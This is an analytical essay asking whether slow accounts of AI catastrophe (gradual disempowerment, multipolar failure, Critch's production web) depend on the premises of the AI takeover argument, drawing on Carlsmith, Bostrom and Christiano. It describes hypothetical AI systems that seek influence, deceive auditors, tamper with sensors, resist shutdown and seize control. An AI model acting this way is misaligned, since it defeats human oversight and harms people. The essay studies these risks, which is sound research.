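# Do gradual disempowerment and multipolar failure depend on the AI takeover argument?

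## The takeover argument and two ways another argument can depend on it

Gradual disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them step by step. Multipolar failure is a catastrophe that arises when many actors using AI, such as firms and states, interact, and none of them is the main cause. In both, people lose control gradually, and no single seizure of power causes most of the damage. Accounts of AI catastrophe that follow this pattern are called "slow accounts" here.

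The takeover argument is older and better known than the arguments about gradual disempowerment and multipolar failure. It holds that capable AI systems with goals people did not intend will seek power and take it from humanity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces most work on existential risk from AI to this argument and to fears of deliberate misuse. That work includes methods for keeping AI systems honest and tests for dangerous abilities.

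If the slow accounts rest on the same premises as the takeover argument, a way of giving AI systems the right goals would remove both dangers. If they rest on different premises, that solution could work perfectly and still leave one danger in place. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours takes the second possibility seriously in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, warning that humanity could lose its power even if developers stop AI systems from scheming. It also reports disagreement about how this problem relates to the others.

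### Five premises of the takeover argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the takeover argument its best-known form. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, later broke it into six premises and put a probability on each. Five are enough for a comparison with the slow accounts:

1. Capability: AI systems come to outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
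2. Lasting goals: some of these systems plan and act towards goals that reach beyond the task in hand.
3. Misalignment: some of those goals are not the ones people meant the systems to have.
4. Usefulness of power: more power helps with nearly any goal, so these systems seek it.
5. Success: some of them get it, and humanity loses its own power for good.

The conclusion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

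Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, which is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. He allows such a system to consist of many smaller ones working together.

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with "agentic planning", which use a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carry them out. He also requires "strategic awareness", meaning that the model covers what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith does not require long-term objectives, so the premise of lasting goals goes beyond his definition. An earlier paper, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), relies on this stronger premise. Its argument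 that an AI would protect its own existence begins with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. A system whose goals don't extend beyond its current answer has much less reason to stay switched on.

Arguments for misalignment usually start from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent system could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that bad goals are likely. Carlsmith addresses likelihood by arguing that developers will find it much harder to build capable planners that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look good enough to deploy. He also expects developers to have strong incentives to deploy something.

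Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, supports the premise about power. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. These aims include staying in existence and keeping one's goals from being altered. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction of the 2014 book, lists acquiring as many physical resources as possible as one such aim.

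Carlsmith explains why this step matters by comparing a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people cleaning up after it. He argues that the harm from an AI system that does not seek power is limited by the power it already holds, and that such a system would not resist when people tried to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. This directly challenges the slow accounts, although Carlsmith was writing about the unintended behaviour of AI systems, not about firms and governments that have good reasons of their own to keep those systems running.

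Bostrom and Carlsmith differ on what a successful takeover involves. Bostrom argues in his book, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every rival by being first, and form a "singleton", a single agent able to shape the whole future. He adds the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Carlsmith's argument requires only that the power-seeking of many systems add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and he puts less weight than Bostrom on sudden leaps in capability or on one dominant actor.

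So the takeover argument does not require a fast takeover, or one that ends with a single AI system in control. Discussions of the slow accounts often miss this. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts gradual scenarios with "conventional" ones in which AI systems rapidly seize control, and he puts Carlsmith's report in the conventional group. It belongs there because the loss of control it describes is caused by AI systems seeking power, and that cause distinguishes the two groups much better than speed does.

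The number of systems is not much better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on *the polarity problem*, call a scenario unipolar if one extremely powerful AI shapes the future, and multipolar if several do, through cooperation or conflict. Until recently, most discussion assumed the unipolar case, according to the essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think multipolar outcomes are probably safer. Suppose that one advanced system in ten shares human values. A single winner then gives humanity a one-in-ten chance, whereas in a large population of systems, a tenth would side with humanity. They concede that long wars among the machines might still kill human bystanders.

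Their reason for reassurance does not apply to the slow accounts. Every system in their scenarios seeks power by definition, and having more systems helps because some of them have the right values. In a multipolar failure, the harm comes from the interaction between systems, and it might occur even if every system is loyal to its owner.

### What the slow accounts have in common

Paul Christiano's 2019 story of slow failure after failed alignment, Andrew Critch's "production web" of automated companies and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people because they need them differ in a good many ways. Underneath they have a common skeleton, which also comes to five premises:

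1. Capability: AI systems become able to do most of the work people do, decisions included, better or more cheaply.
2. Replacement: firms, states and other institutions hand that work to them.
3. Competition: institutions that keep people in place lose ground to those that do not, so holding back does not last.
4. Failed coordination: people do not manage to agree on a limit, and enforce it, in time.
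5. Permanence: by the time people want their influence back, they have no means of recovering it.

Kulveit and colleagues explicitly state that the process needs no coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, because individuals and institutions following their local incentives can drive it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give gradual loss a separate causal chain from those that involve a disaster. Authority passes to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They add that delegation alone does not show that agency has been lost, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system.

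The premise that coordination fails is the most obvious one to doubt. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements against AI, open conflict and reversals, like those other technologies have faced. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. But that is another reinforcing loop, and this answer explains little about how opposition forms or when it wins.

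The two lists share their first premise, but the arguments require different versions of it. The takeover argument requires AI that is very good at a few tasks that confer power, while the slow accounts require AI that can do many kinds of work cheaply. A system that could outwit every general but could not run a supermarket's supply chain would support the takeover argument but would do little to support the slow accounts.

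The takeover argument and the slow accounts also both depend on the loss of human power being permanent and catastrophic. In a takeover, the systems that hold power have a reason to keep it, which explains the permanence. The slow accounts need another explanation. It is also easier to call a takeover a catastrophe, because Carlsmith restricts his concern to disempowerment that runaway systems impose on people. In the slow accounts, people give up control through a long series of choices, and 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of the result could look like a utopia under benevolent management.

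Both arguments also involve competition. For Carlsmith, it is a risk factor that makes the deployment of dangerous systems more likely. In the slow accounts, it is the central mechanism, because it makes automation necessary for survival.

The remaining premises (lasting goals, misalignment and the usefulness of power) appear in the takeover argument but not in the outline of the slow accounts. The slow accounts could still depend on them, because an argument can need a premise that nobody has written down. Classifications that list two risks separately can suggest that they are independent, but the risks may still have a cause in common. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), for instance, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate items among six catastrophic risks.

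### Descent, dependence and how to test for them

One argument can depend on another in two ways, and debates about gradual disempowerment and multipolar failure tend to confuse the two. The first is historical descent, where people developed one argument from the other after reading it or working in its tradition. If one argument fails when a premise of the other is false, that is premise dependence.

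One argument can descend from another without depending on its premises. For example, a couple thinks about selling their house because a neighbour has told them that the roof is failing. While adding up the cost of repairs, they check their heating bills and find that they cannot afford to keep the house warm. Then a surveyor reports that the roof is sound. The couple might never have thought of the heating argument without the roof argument, but the heating argument still holds after the surveyor's report because they still cannot afford to heat the house.

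If the couple had instead never seen a heating bill and had estimated their costs only from the heat they expected to lose through a bad roof, the surveyor's report would defeat both arguments, even if they never listed a failing roof in their calculations.

We can therefore test for premise dependence by supposing that one premise of the takeover argument is false, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking whether the slow accounts still end in catastrophe. Removing the capability premise isn't very informative, because both arguments fail without it, and sharing a premise doesn't make either one a branch of the other. The test is more useful for premises stated only in the takeover argument.

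Dependence can be a matter of degree. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies these to get the probability of the whole. He put it at about 5 per cent by 2070, and in May 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. If any premise has a probability of zero, so does the whole. The probability of the slow accounts may fall less when a premise fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a slow catastrophe is 10 per cent in a world where some AI systems have unintended goals. If it is still 9 per cent in a world where none has, the slow accounts hardly depend on misalignment. If it falls to 1 per cent, they depend heavily on the takeover argument. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking an essential step lowers the risk along one pathway but may leave other routes to the same end open.

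Misalignment is the premise whose removal matters most for research, but assuming it away requires defining alignment. A broad enough definition settles whether the other arguments depend on misalignment. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) let "AI system" cover anything from a decision-making tool to a society of machines, and they call an AI technology that humanity cannot stop "misaligned" if humanity cannot survive it. By these definitions, a production web that ended human life would be a misaligned AI system, and solving alignment would prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues also use "misaligned" broadly, applying it to economies and states as well as machines.

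A narrower sense of alignment keeps the question open. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he means intent alignment, where an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An intent-aligned system can still misread an instruction or miss a side effect, and the definition doesn't require that what the operator wants is good for anyone else.

Single-single alignment is alignment between one AI system and the one person or organisation it serves. Critch and Krueger consider this a sensible place for research to begin. But they point out that once one person can delegate a task to one system, many people will soon delegate to many copies, and their combined behaviour could cause a catastrophe with no single system to blame.

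Removing the misalignment premise therefore means supposing that every AI system in use is intent-aligned with whoever operates it. This is a stronger supposition than that a technical solution exists, since careless developers might ignore one. Even so, the basic structure of the slow accounts seems to survive. A firm can replace its staff with perfectly obedient systems, and competition from rivals can leave it little choice. Kulveit and colleagues accordingly call methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient". But this basic structure does not explain why a world run by obedient systems should turn out badly for the people they obey. Each slow account explains this differently, and Christiano's explanation relies partly on systems that try to expand their own influence, which reintroduces a premise of the takeover argument.

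## Christiano's 2019 account of slow failure after failed alignment

Paul Christiano's March 2019 blog post *What failure looks like* is the best evidence that the slow accounts are an offshoot of the takeover argument. Christiano, who once led OpenAI's team for aligning language models, thinks failure will probably look different from the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He describes the failure he expects in two parts. In Part I, society becomes very good at pursuing goals it can measure and loses control of everything else. In Part II, AI systems that expand their own influence come to run much of the world and then stop cooperating. He calls these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment".

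That condition applies to the whole post. Christiano changes how fast the takeover happens and how many AI systems are involved, but he keeps the premise that AI systems are not trying to do what people want. He also does not claim that his concerns are new. He presents Part II as an instance of "optimization daemons", an older idea in alignment research about subsystems that arise inside a search process and pursue their own goals. He adds that if AI abilities advance fast enough, his expectations move back towards the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

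Christiano thought AI could also cause a disaster without being misaligned. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, listed several scenarios that the post seemed to leave out. Christiano replied that some of them, such as AI-powered propaganda that drives people effectively insane, were different problems, "not related to intent alignment per se", and that he was only trying to clarify what happens when intent alignment fails. The post is therefore good evidence about what his own account depends on, but much weaker evidence about accounts of slow failure in general.

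### Part I: goals that are easy to measure

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and repeat the ones that work. But if they want to help Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, they can't quickly measure whether they succeeded, so they have to understand why a piece of advice would turn out well. Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies and keep the ones that score best, so it makes persuading Bob much easier but is far less useful for helping him decide.

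Christiano gives several pairs of goals that look alike but diverge under this kind of pressure, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or increasing one's wealth on paper and increasing one's effective control over resources. A police force that trains its systems to reduce complaints and make people feel safe may get good results at first, because preventing crime is one way to do both. Eventually the systems hide the force's failures and suppress complaints instead. Investors own shares in more and more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have.

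For a while, people notice such failures and repair them with better metrics and rules against the worst abuses. As the economy becomes more complicated, designing repairs becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too. The new systems again pursue something measurable. By this stage, "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers" opposes any large attempt at reform. States that slow down fall behind their rivals economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is. In the end, people can no longer really influence where their society is going.

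Christiano says less about why nobody could reverse this later. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposes five mechanisms that could make the failures of Part I permanent: short-term incentives that defeat collective action, companies that capture their regulators, uncertainty about whether things are going badly, dependence on AI combined with the loss of human skills, and opposition from the AI systems. Only the last clearly belongs to the takeover argument.

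Several early readers doubted that Part I would get that far. Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make the problem worse, since human organisations already pursue what they can measure, and a general intelligence should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano replied that he was describing what was most likely to go wrong with machine learning as it then existed, and that AI need not always be best at pursuing measurable goals. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, by using AI to improve human reasoning.

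Jan Kulveit, who six years later was the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also commented. He suggested that human values might be combinations of measurable goals and complicated models of the world, in which case good proxies could represent them. His comment is relevant to whether the paper descends historically from Christiano's account, because it shows that he knew the account years earlier, but it does not show that he borrowed its premises.

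### Part II: influence-seeking systems

An influence-seeking system is one that tends to increase its own power. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He argues that training could easily produce influence-seeking AI systems too. Training generates many candidate policies, meaning ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that perform well. Once some candidates understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also perform well, because performing well is how it gains influence. Developers who look only at the scores cannot distinguish it from a candidate that actually pursues the goal they intended.

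Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such a policy. He worries that it might be often, because the intended goal is a narrow target while a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, a claim close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. But training changes policies a little at a time, so it might arrive at roughly the right goal before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

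In the comments, Christiano added that he was more worried about selection within the training process than about a system that starts with a goal and works out that influence would help. Selection can favour patterns that expand their influence whether or not anyone specified a goal that calls for it. So he keeps the takeover argument's premise about power but supports it in a second way, which requires less foresight from the machines.

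These systems would be hard to weed out. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Once the systems can outthink human inspectors, people need automated inspectors, and the same pressure applies to them.

At first, influence-seeking systems would gain influence by doing useful work, such as earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People would learn to prevent the small failures, so they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into a larger response.

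Eventually society would become unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at about the same time. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. Christiano expects this failure to begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong and the disturbance spreads to others. He also allows for a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out.

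Richard Ngo, another commenter, questioned why the systems would all turn at once. He argued that the most influential ones would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which might be impossible to recover from but is very unlikely. Dai answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong mechanism for coordinating. This did not satisfy Ngo, who reread the post about a year later and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He found the post too vague about whether the systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, and about how well they would have to cooperate.

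Christiano (2023) gave a fuller answer in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers. As long as takeover is impossible, every AI system does best by behaving well, because other systems would stop or report it if it misbehaved. Once the systems could succeed by acting together, both obedience and takeover are stable, because each system obeys if it expects the rest to obey and crush a rebel, and joins a takeover if it expects the rest to join. A war, or a few early defections that other systems notice, could tip the world from obedience to takeover. Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup.

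The explanation does not require a pact among the systems, which removes part of Ngo's objection. But it does require the most capable systems to share the same flaw, perhaps because developers trained them in similar ways. If half of them were loyal, the loyal ones would have good reason to keep policing the others. Christiano called the talk's conclusions somewhat speculative, with probabilities in the tens of per cent.

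Zack M. Davis nominated this post in the forum's review of the best posts of 2019. He wrote that he had not understood Part II at first but had come to see it as the classic treacherous turn, "piecemeal across Society in different systems". That is a fair description. The main difference from Bostrom's version is that Part II involves many systems already at work throughout the economy.

### Robot armies

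Soon after the post appeared, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, challenged the easy reading of Part I as a catastrophe without a takeover. He told Christiano that the post's phrasing misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world, and pointed to a Vox article whose author had come away with that impression. Shulman argued that every effective army in a society this automated would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome.

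Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that the word "influence" was probably misleading, since he had meant it to include control of the military. He also agreed that robot armies were important to Part II, but he expected people to lose before any army was strong enough to defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war.

Christiano pushed back more on Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to act in ways that produce video footage people find acceptable, but that society could still go badly wrong while the footage looked fine. Shulman reminded him of his earlier warning that an AI trained this way might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that even if alignment failed, people would most likely avoid such blatant failures for a long time, because most ways of corrupting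 a sensor go through stages that a weaker AI could recognise.

Christiano then conceded the main point: "I agree there is a robot takeover shortly later in objective time". He suggested the gap might be about a year, because he expected technological change to be extremely fast by then. He also called Part I misleading on this point and singled out its last sentence, which describes a future in which humanity has spread through the stars and its present values are one weak force among many.

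Christiano argued that once robot armies are killing people, the chance to prevent it has long gone, so a useful account of failure should concentrate on the period before. This is sensible advice about where to intervene, but it makes the slow loss of control in Part I the run-up to a takeover rather than an alternative to one.

Shulman doubted that the slow phase would last even that long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. SoerenMind, another commenter, questioned the hopeful half of this argument because partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment.

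### Whether the systems in Part I are agents

Some readers took Part I to describe how competition makes narrow systems with no plans of their own, such as a news feed trained to collect clicks, more and more harmful. This reading would also make Part I independent of the takeover argument, because it would not require AI systems to have lasting goals or pursue power.

Christiano has rejected that reading. He meant the systems in both parts to understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve their goals. The trial and error in Part I is how people choose between systems they do not understand. Clarke's very short summary of the post likewise begins with "many agentic AI systems" spreading through society, before dividing the story into its two endings. A capable planner with a measurable goal also may not stop at moderate methods. In a comment on Clarke's longer post, Donald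 Hobson imagined an AI in charge of law enforcement. He suggested that it might begin with education programmes and cuts in lead pollution, and find no clear line between those and rewiring people's brains.

In 2021, Christiano wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which is close to an expanded Part I and makes the planning explicit. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue that objective. In this story, inner alignment turns out to be surprisingly easy, and the systems keep trying to produce results that people will judge to be good, as they were trained to do.

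The trouble begins when AI designs factories and weapons that people can't understand and can judge only by results. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the communications to make everything look fine.

People respond sensibly by penalising fraud when it comes to light, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that people would later recognise as a problem. Meanwhile, machines take over building and maintaining the sensors, and human experts can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Finally, the systems disable the sensors, seize the datacentres and replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

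Christiano did not offer this story as his best guess. It assumes that alignment is harder and society more competent than he expected, and it ends worse than he expected. He put it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The ending still matters to the question of dependence because the systems do not start out seeking power. They pursue a goal that people gave them, and they take control because that is the surest way to keep the reports looking good. Christiano counts every machine in the story as misaligned, and he raised a related objection to Critch's account of competing firms.

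By the end of that year, he was describing a less violent scenario as his default. He said on AXRP that the world "will gradually drift off the rails" as people understand less and less of what is going on. He compared humanity to a man who is rich on paper and gives his subordinates instructions, but nothing ever happens and he never learns whom to hold responsible.

Christiano explained the lack of violence in his slow account by saying that people would probably not push back very hard. By default, he expected AI systems to be running most of the militaries that mattered. If people tried to take their work back from these systems, they would have no equally efficient way to do it, and the systems could stop them. He thought the result might then look more like violent conflict. So although the account seems to have no takeover in it, it still assumes misaligned AI systems that could win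 a conflict if people resisted.

### Removing the premises from each part

If every AI system in use were intent-aligned with its operator, Part II would lose its main cause, because no AI system would be looking for a chance to seize control. Automated systems could still fail together during a war or a cyberattack, because depending on brittle machines is dangerous even when they are aligned. But Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary accident is that his scenario leaves behind a group of powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of. Without those systems, the survivors of a terrible accident could try to rebuild. Part II therefore depends on misalignment and power-seeking about as heavily as Carlsmith's argument does. It depends less on lasting goals, because selection can favour a pattern that spreads even if the pattern has no long-term plan.

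Part I holds up slightly better under the same supposition. An intent-aligned police system would tell its operators about the crimes missing from their statistics, and an intent-aligned adviser would tell investors that their money was achieving nothing. Some of the harm would remain. A company's owners might want profit above all, and a loyal system could help them manipulate customers and capture regulators. But the customers and regulators would also have loyal systems, which would explain what was happening and help them respond.

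A different version of the test supposes that the systems are misaligned but never seek power, so they pursue bad proxies but let people change them. Society might still suffer for a long time, since a technology can be hard to give up once the economy depends on it. But repairing a technology is usually easier than giving it up. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to account for what viewers said they valued. The harm in Part I would become an existential catastrophe only if such repairs failed permanently. Christiano's main reason to expect this is that the systems themselves would oppose the repairs, which this version of the test rules out. Clarke's other mechanisms might replace that reason, but they explain delay more clearly than permanent loss.

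So the strongest version of the offshoot thesis is right about Christiano. Part II is a takeover argument with many machines, and Part I probably needs the same premises to end in an existential catastrophe. His account leaves room for a more independent argument in one place. He writes that his concern about influence-seeking applies equally to reasoning inside a single computer and to reasoning spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents". A company that puts growth above everything else could be an influence-seeking system in this sense even if every AI inside it did exactly what its operator wanted.

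## Critch's account of failure through competition among automated firms

Two years after Christiano's post, Andrew Critch built an account of catastrophe around companies of this kind. Critch has worked as an algorithmic stock trader and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much to develop the takeover argument. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. He thinks aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough to prevent this, and might be harder than changing how society is organised.

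### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP, for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route and the others follow, and different people may be in front at different times. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

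Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert on the forum), who advised Critch on the concept, explained the second property in terms of roles. To understand a market's behaviour, he would look at whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before considering what any particular firm might do.

The restaurant example differs from the economy in two ways. The walkers all want dinner, whereas nobody in Critch's stories wants humanity to die out. And a company that strays from the group often goes bankrupt instead of catching up, and a competitor takes its customers.

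Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from a path, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In his main stories, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Companies that produce more slowly lose business to faster ones, regardless of who runs them or why they are slower. If people work more slowly than machines, companies that keep human workers will lose business to those that automate.

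Automated firms can come to dominate the economy even if no firm ever changes its policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start with a tenth of the economy and grow by 20 per cent a year, while firms that keep their human staff grow by 5 per cent. The automated firms will have about 30 per cent of the economy after ten years, 62 per cent after twenty and 86 per cent after thirty. But the firms with human staff also grow throughout, so losing most of their share of the economy does not by itself deprive people of the means to live. Critch therefore needs a further step to get from lost influence to extinction.

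### The production web

Critch's main story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build management assistants that analyze a company's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct staff without their help. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

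The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade heavily with each other. Some work in materials, property, construction and utilities, and others are new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management assistants. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

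For a while, people benefit greatly. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that legal cases against the companies are almost impossible to bring, because antitrust policy depends on whether consumers are worse off. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

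Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people can't stop the companies, because the facilities are too well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until nobody can survive.

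Critch calls this version 1a and then retells it twice with some details changed, though humanity dies out in all three versions. In version 1b, software takes over engineering first, and one of the companies later adapts it to do management. In version 1c, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are spending and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, but the governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

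Critch uses the common ending to argue that the details don't matter. If managers and engineers can lose their jobs in either order, and if banks can either adapt or fall behind, then blocking one of these steps would only change how the ending comes about. For example, a law that protected managers' jobs might turn version 1a into version 1b.

Telling the story in three versions helps explain the idea, but it is weak evidence that events would end that way. Critch wrote all three himself and varied only details that he expected to make no difference. In each one, the companies have opaque learned objectives, governments fail to control them, and the facilities are well defended. To show that the ending doesn't depend on these features either, he would need to tell a version without them.

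A later reviewer of Critch's post had made everyone they mentored in alignment study it, but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. The reviewer mainly doubted Critch's assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a change they dislike. The reviewer expected that more work on the stories could deal with most of these factors, but they could still slow the process, and delay matters a great deal in a story where people fail mainly because they act too late.

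Critch also describes some faster scenarios. In his "flash war", two countries rely on automated systems to detect attacks and promise all-out retaliation. A malfunction sets off a war that kills everyone, whether a machine or an obedient official gives the order. Version 1d of the production web takes little more than a year. Automated trading organisations publish selected news to make themselves popular and give away houses, cars and yachts to discourage opposition. They broker a deal to rid the world of nuclear weapons, and lethal drones are sent to some national leaders to pressure them to comply. Three of the organisations then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

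### Two explanations of the same extinction

Critch offers two explanations of what happens in the production web. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents together destroy humanity, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to increase production leads to processes that gradually exclude people from controlling the world, and eventually from existing. He thinks these are compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different interventions.

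The agent-focused explanation suggests ensuring that every agent has a strong enough preference against human marginalisation and extinction. The agent-agnostic explanation suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch considers both interventions valuable and "arguably necessary", but he says researchers still need to work out how much pressure is tolerable.

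Intent alignment alone would not give every agent such a preference, because an intent-aligned system serves its operator even when the operator's aims harm other people. So even under the agent-focused explanation, a catastrophe could happen with every AI system doing what its operator wants.

But if both interventions are necessary, then competition could destroy humanity even when every agent has a strong preference against it. This is the strongest form of the claim that competition alone is enough. Critch's stories don't test it, because the companies in them have no such preference.

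Reducing competitive pressure might also raise legal problems. Gilbert thought multipolar failure was most likely to come from market failures that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. But antitrust law is usually meant to keep companies competing, and rivals who agreed to automate more slowly might be breaking it.

### Whether misalignment and force are still part of the story

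The first half of the story still works if every AI system in the production web is intent-aligned with the company that uses it, because competition would spread obedient software at least as readily as disobedient software.

Critch says that the companies' objectives could loosely be described as "maximizing production", but their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned to yield productive business practices when the software was new. Such systems are misaligned, because an intent-aligned system would tell a worried board what the company was doing and change course if the board asked. Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, also objected in the comments that these systems were not aligned with their owners.

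The way the companies stop benefiting people supports the same conclusion. They appease people only until nobody can shut them down. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, although it happens slowly and involves no planned attack.

Christiano called Critch's post "similar in many ways" to *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which all the machines are misaligned. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* (Martin and Clarke, 2021) defines a takeover as a scenario in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future, and includes Critch's production web among its seven examples. This suggests that Martin and Clarke also saw misaligned goals as part of Critch's story, but it doesn't make the story a version of the takeover argument, because their definition doesn't require the systems to seek or seize power.

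Competition could do some of the same damage without misaligned goals. Factories with obedient workers have polluted many rivers because their owners kept the profits and shared the harm with everyone downstream. Similarly, a company with perfectly obedient software might drain an underground water supply, and if it stopped, its rivals might drain it anyway. The ending could therefore come about even if the machines deliver the profit their owners want, because the owners fail to agree on a limit. But the owners need water and oxygen too, so they would have to keep failing to agree until the damage threatened their own lives.

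Force also matters to the ending of Critch's story. People can't stop the companies because the facilities are well defended and because people depend on them. Without the defences, people could switch the machines off, although their dependence means that doing so might cause terrible hardship.

Competition could produce the defences even if every AI system were obedient and none wanted power. Owners could order them for the same reasons they lock their warehouses, and people who depended on the companies might fight to protect them, as version 1c implies. In version 1d, the organisations covering the Earth with factories fortify themselves against each other in case of a future war. This version of slow failure would still involve force, though, because the companies would use it to keep people from regaining control.

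Critch departs most clearly from the takeover argument in explaining why power accumulates. Like Christiano, he relies on selection, but in the production web it acts on companies instead of on policies in training. Companies that produce and expand quickly outlast the others. This replaces the premise about the usefulness of power with a premise about competition. Competition doesn't explain why the successful companies would ignore what their owners want, so Critch also relies on misaligned objectives.

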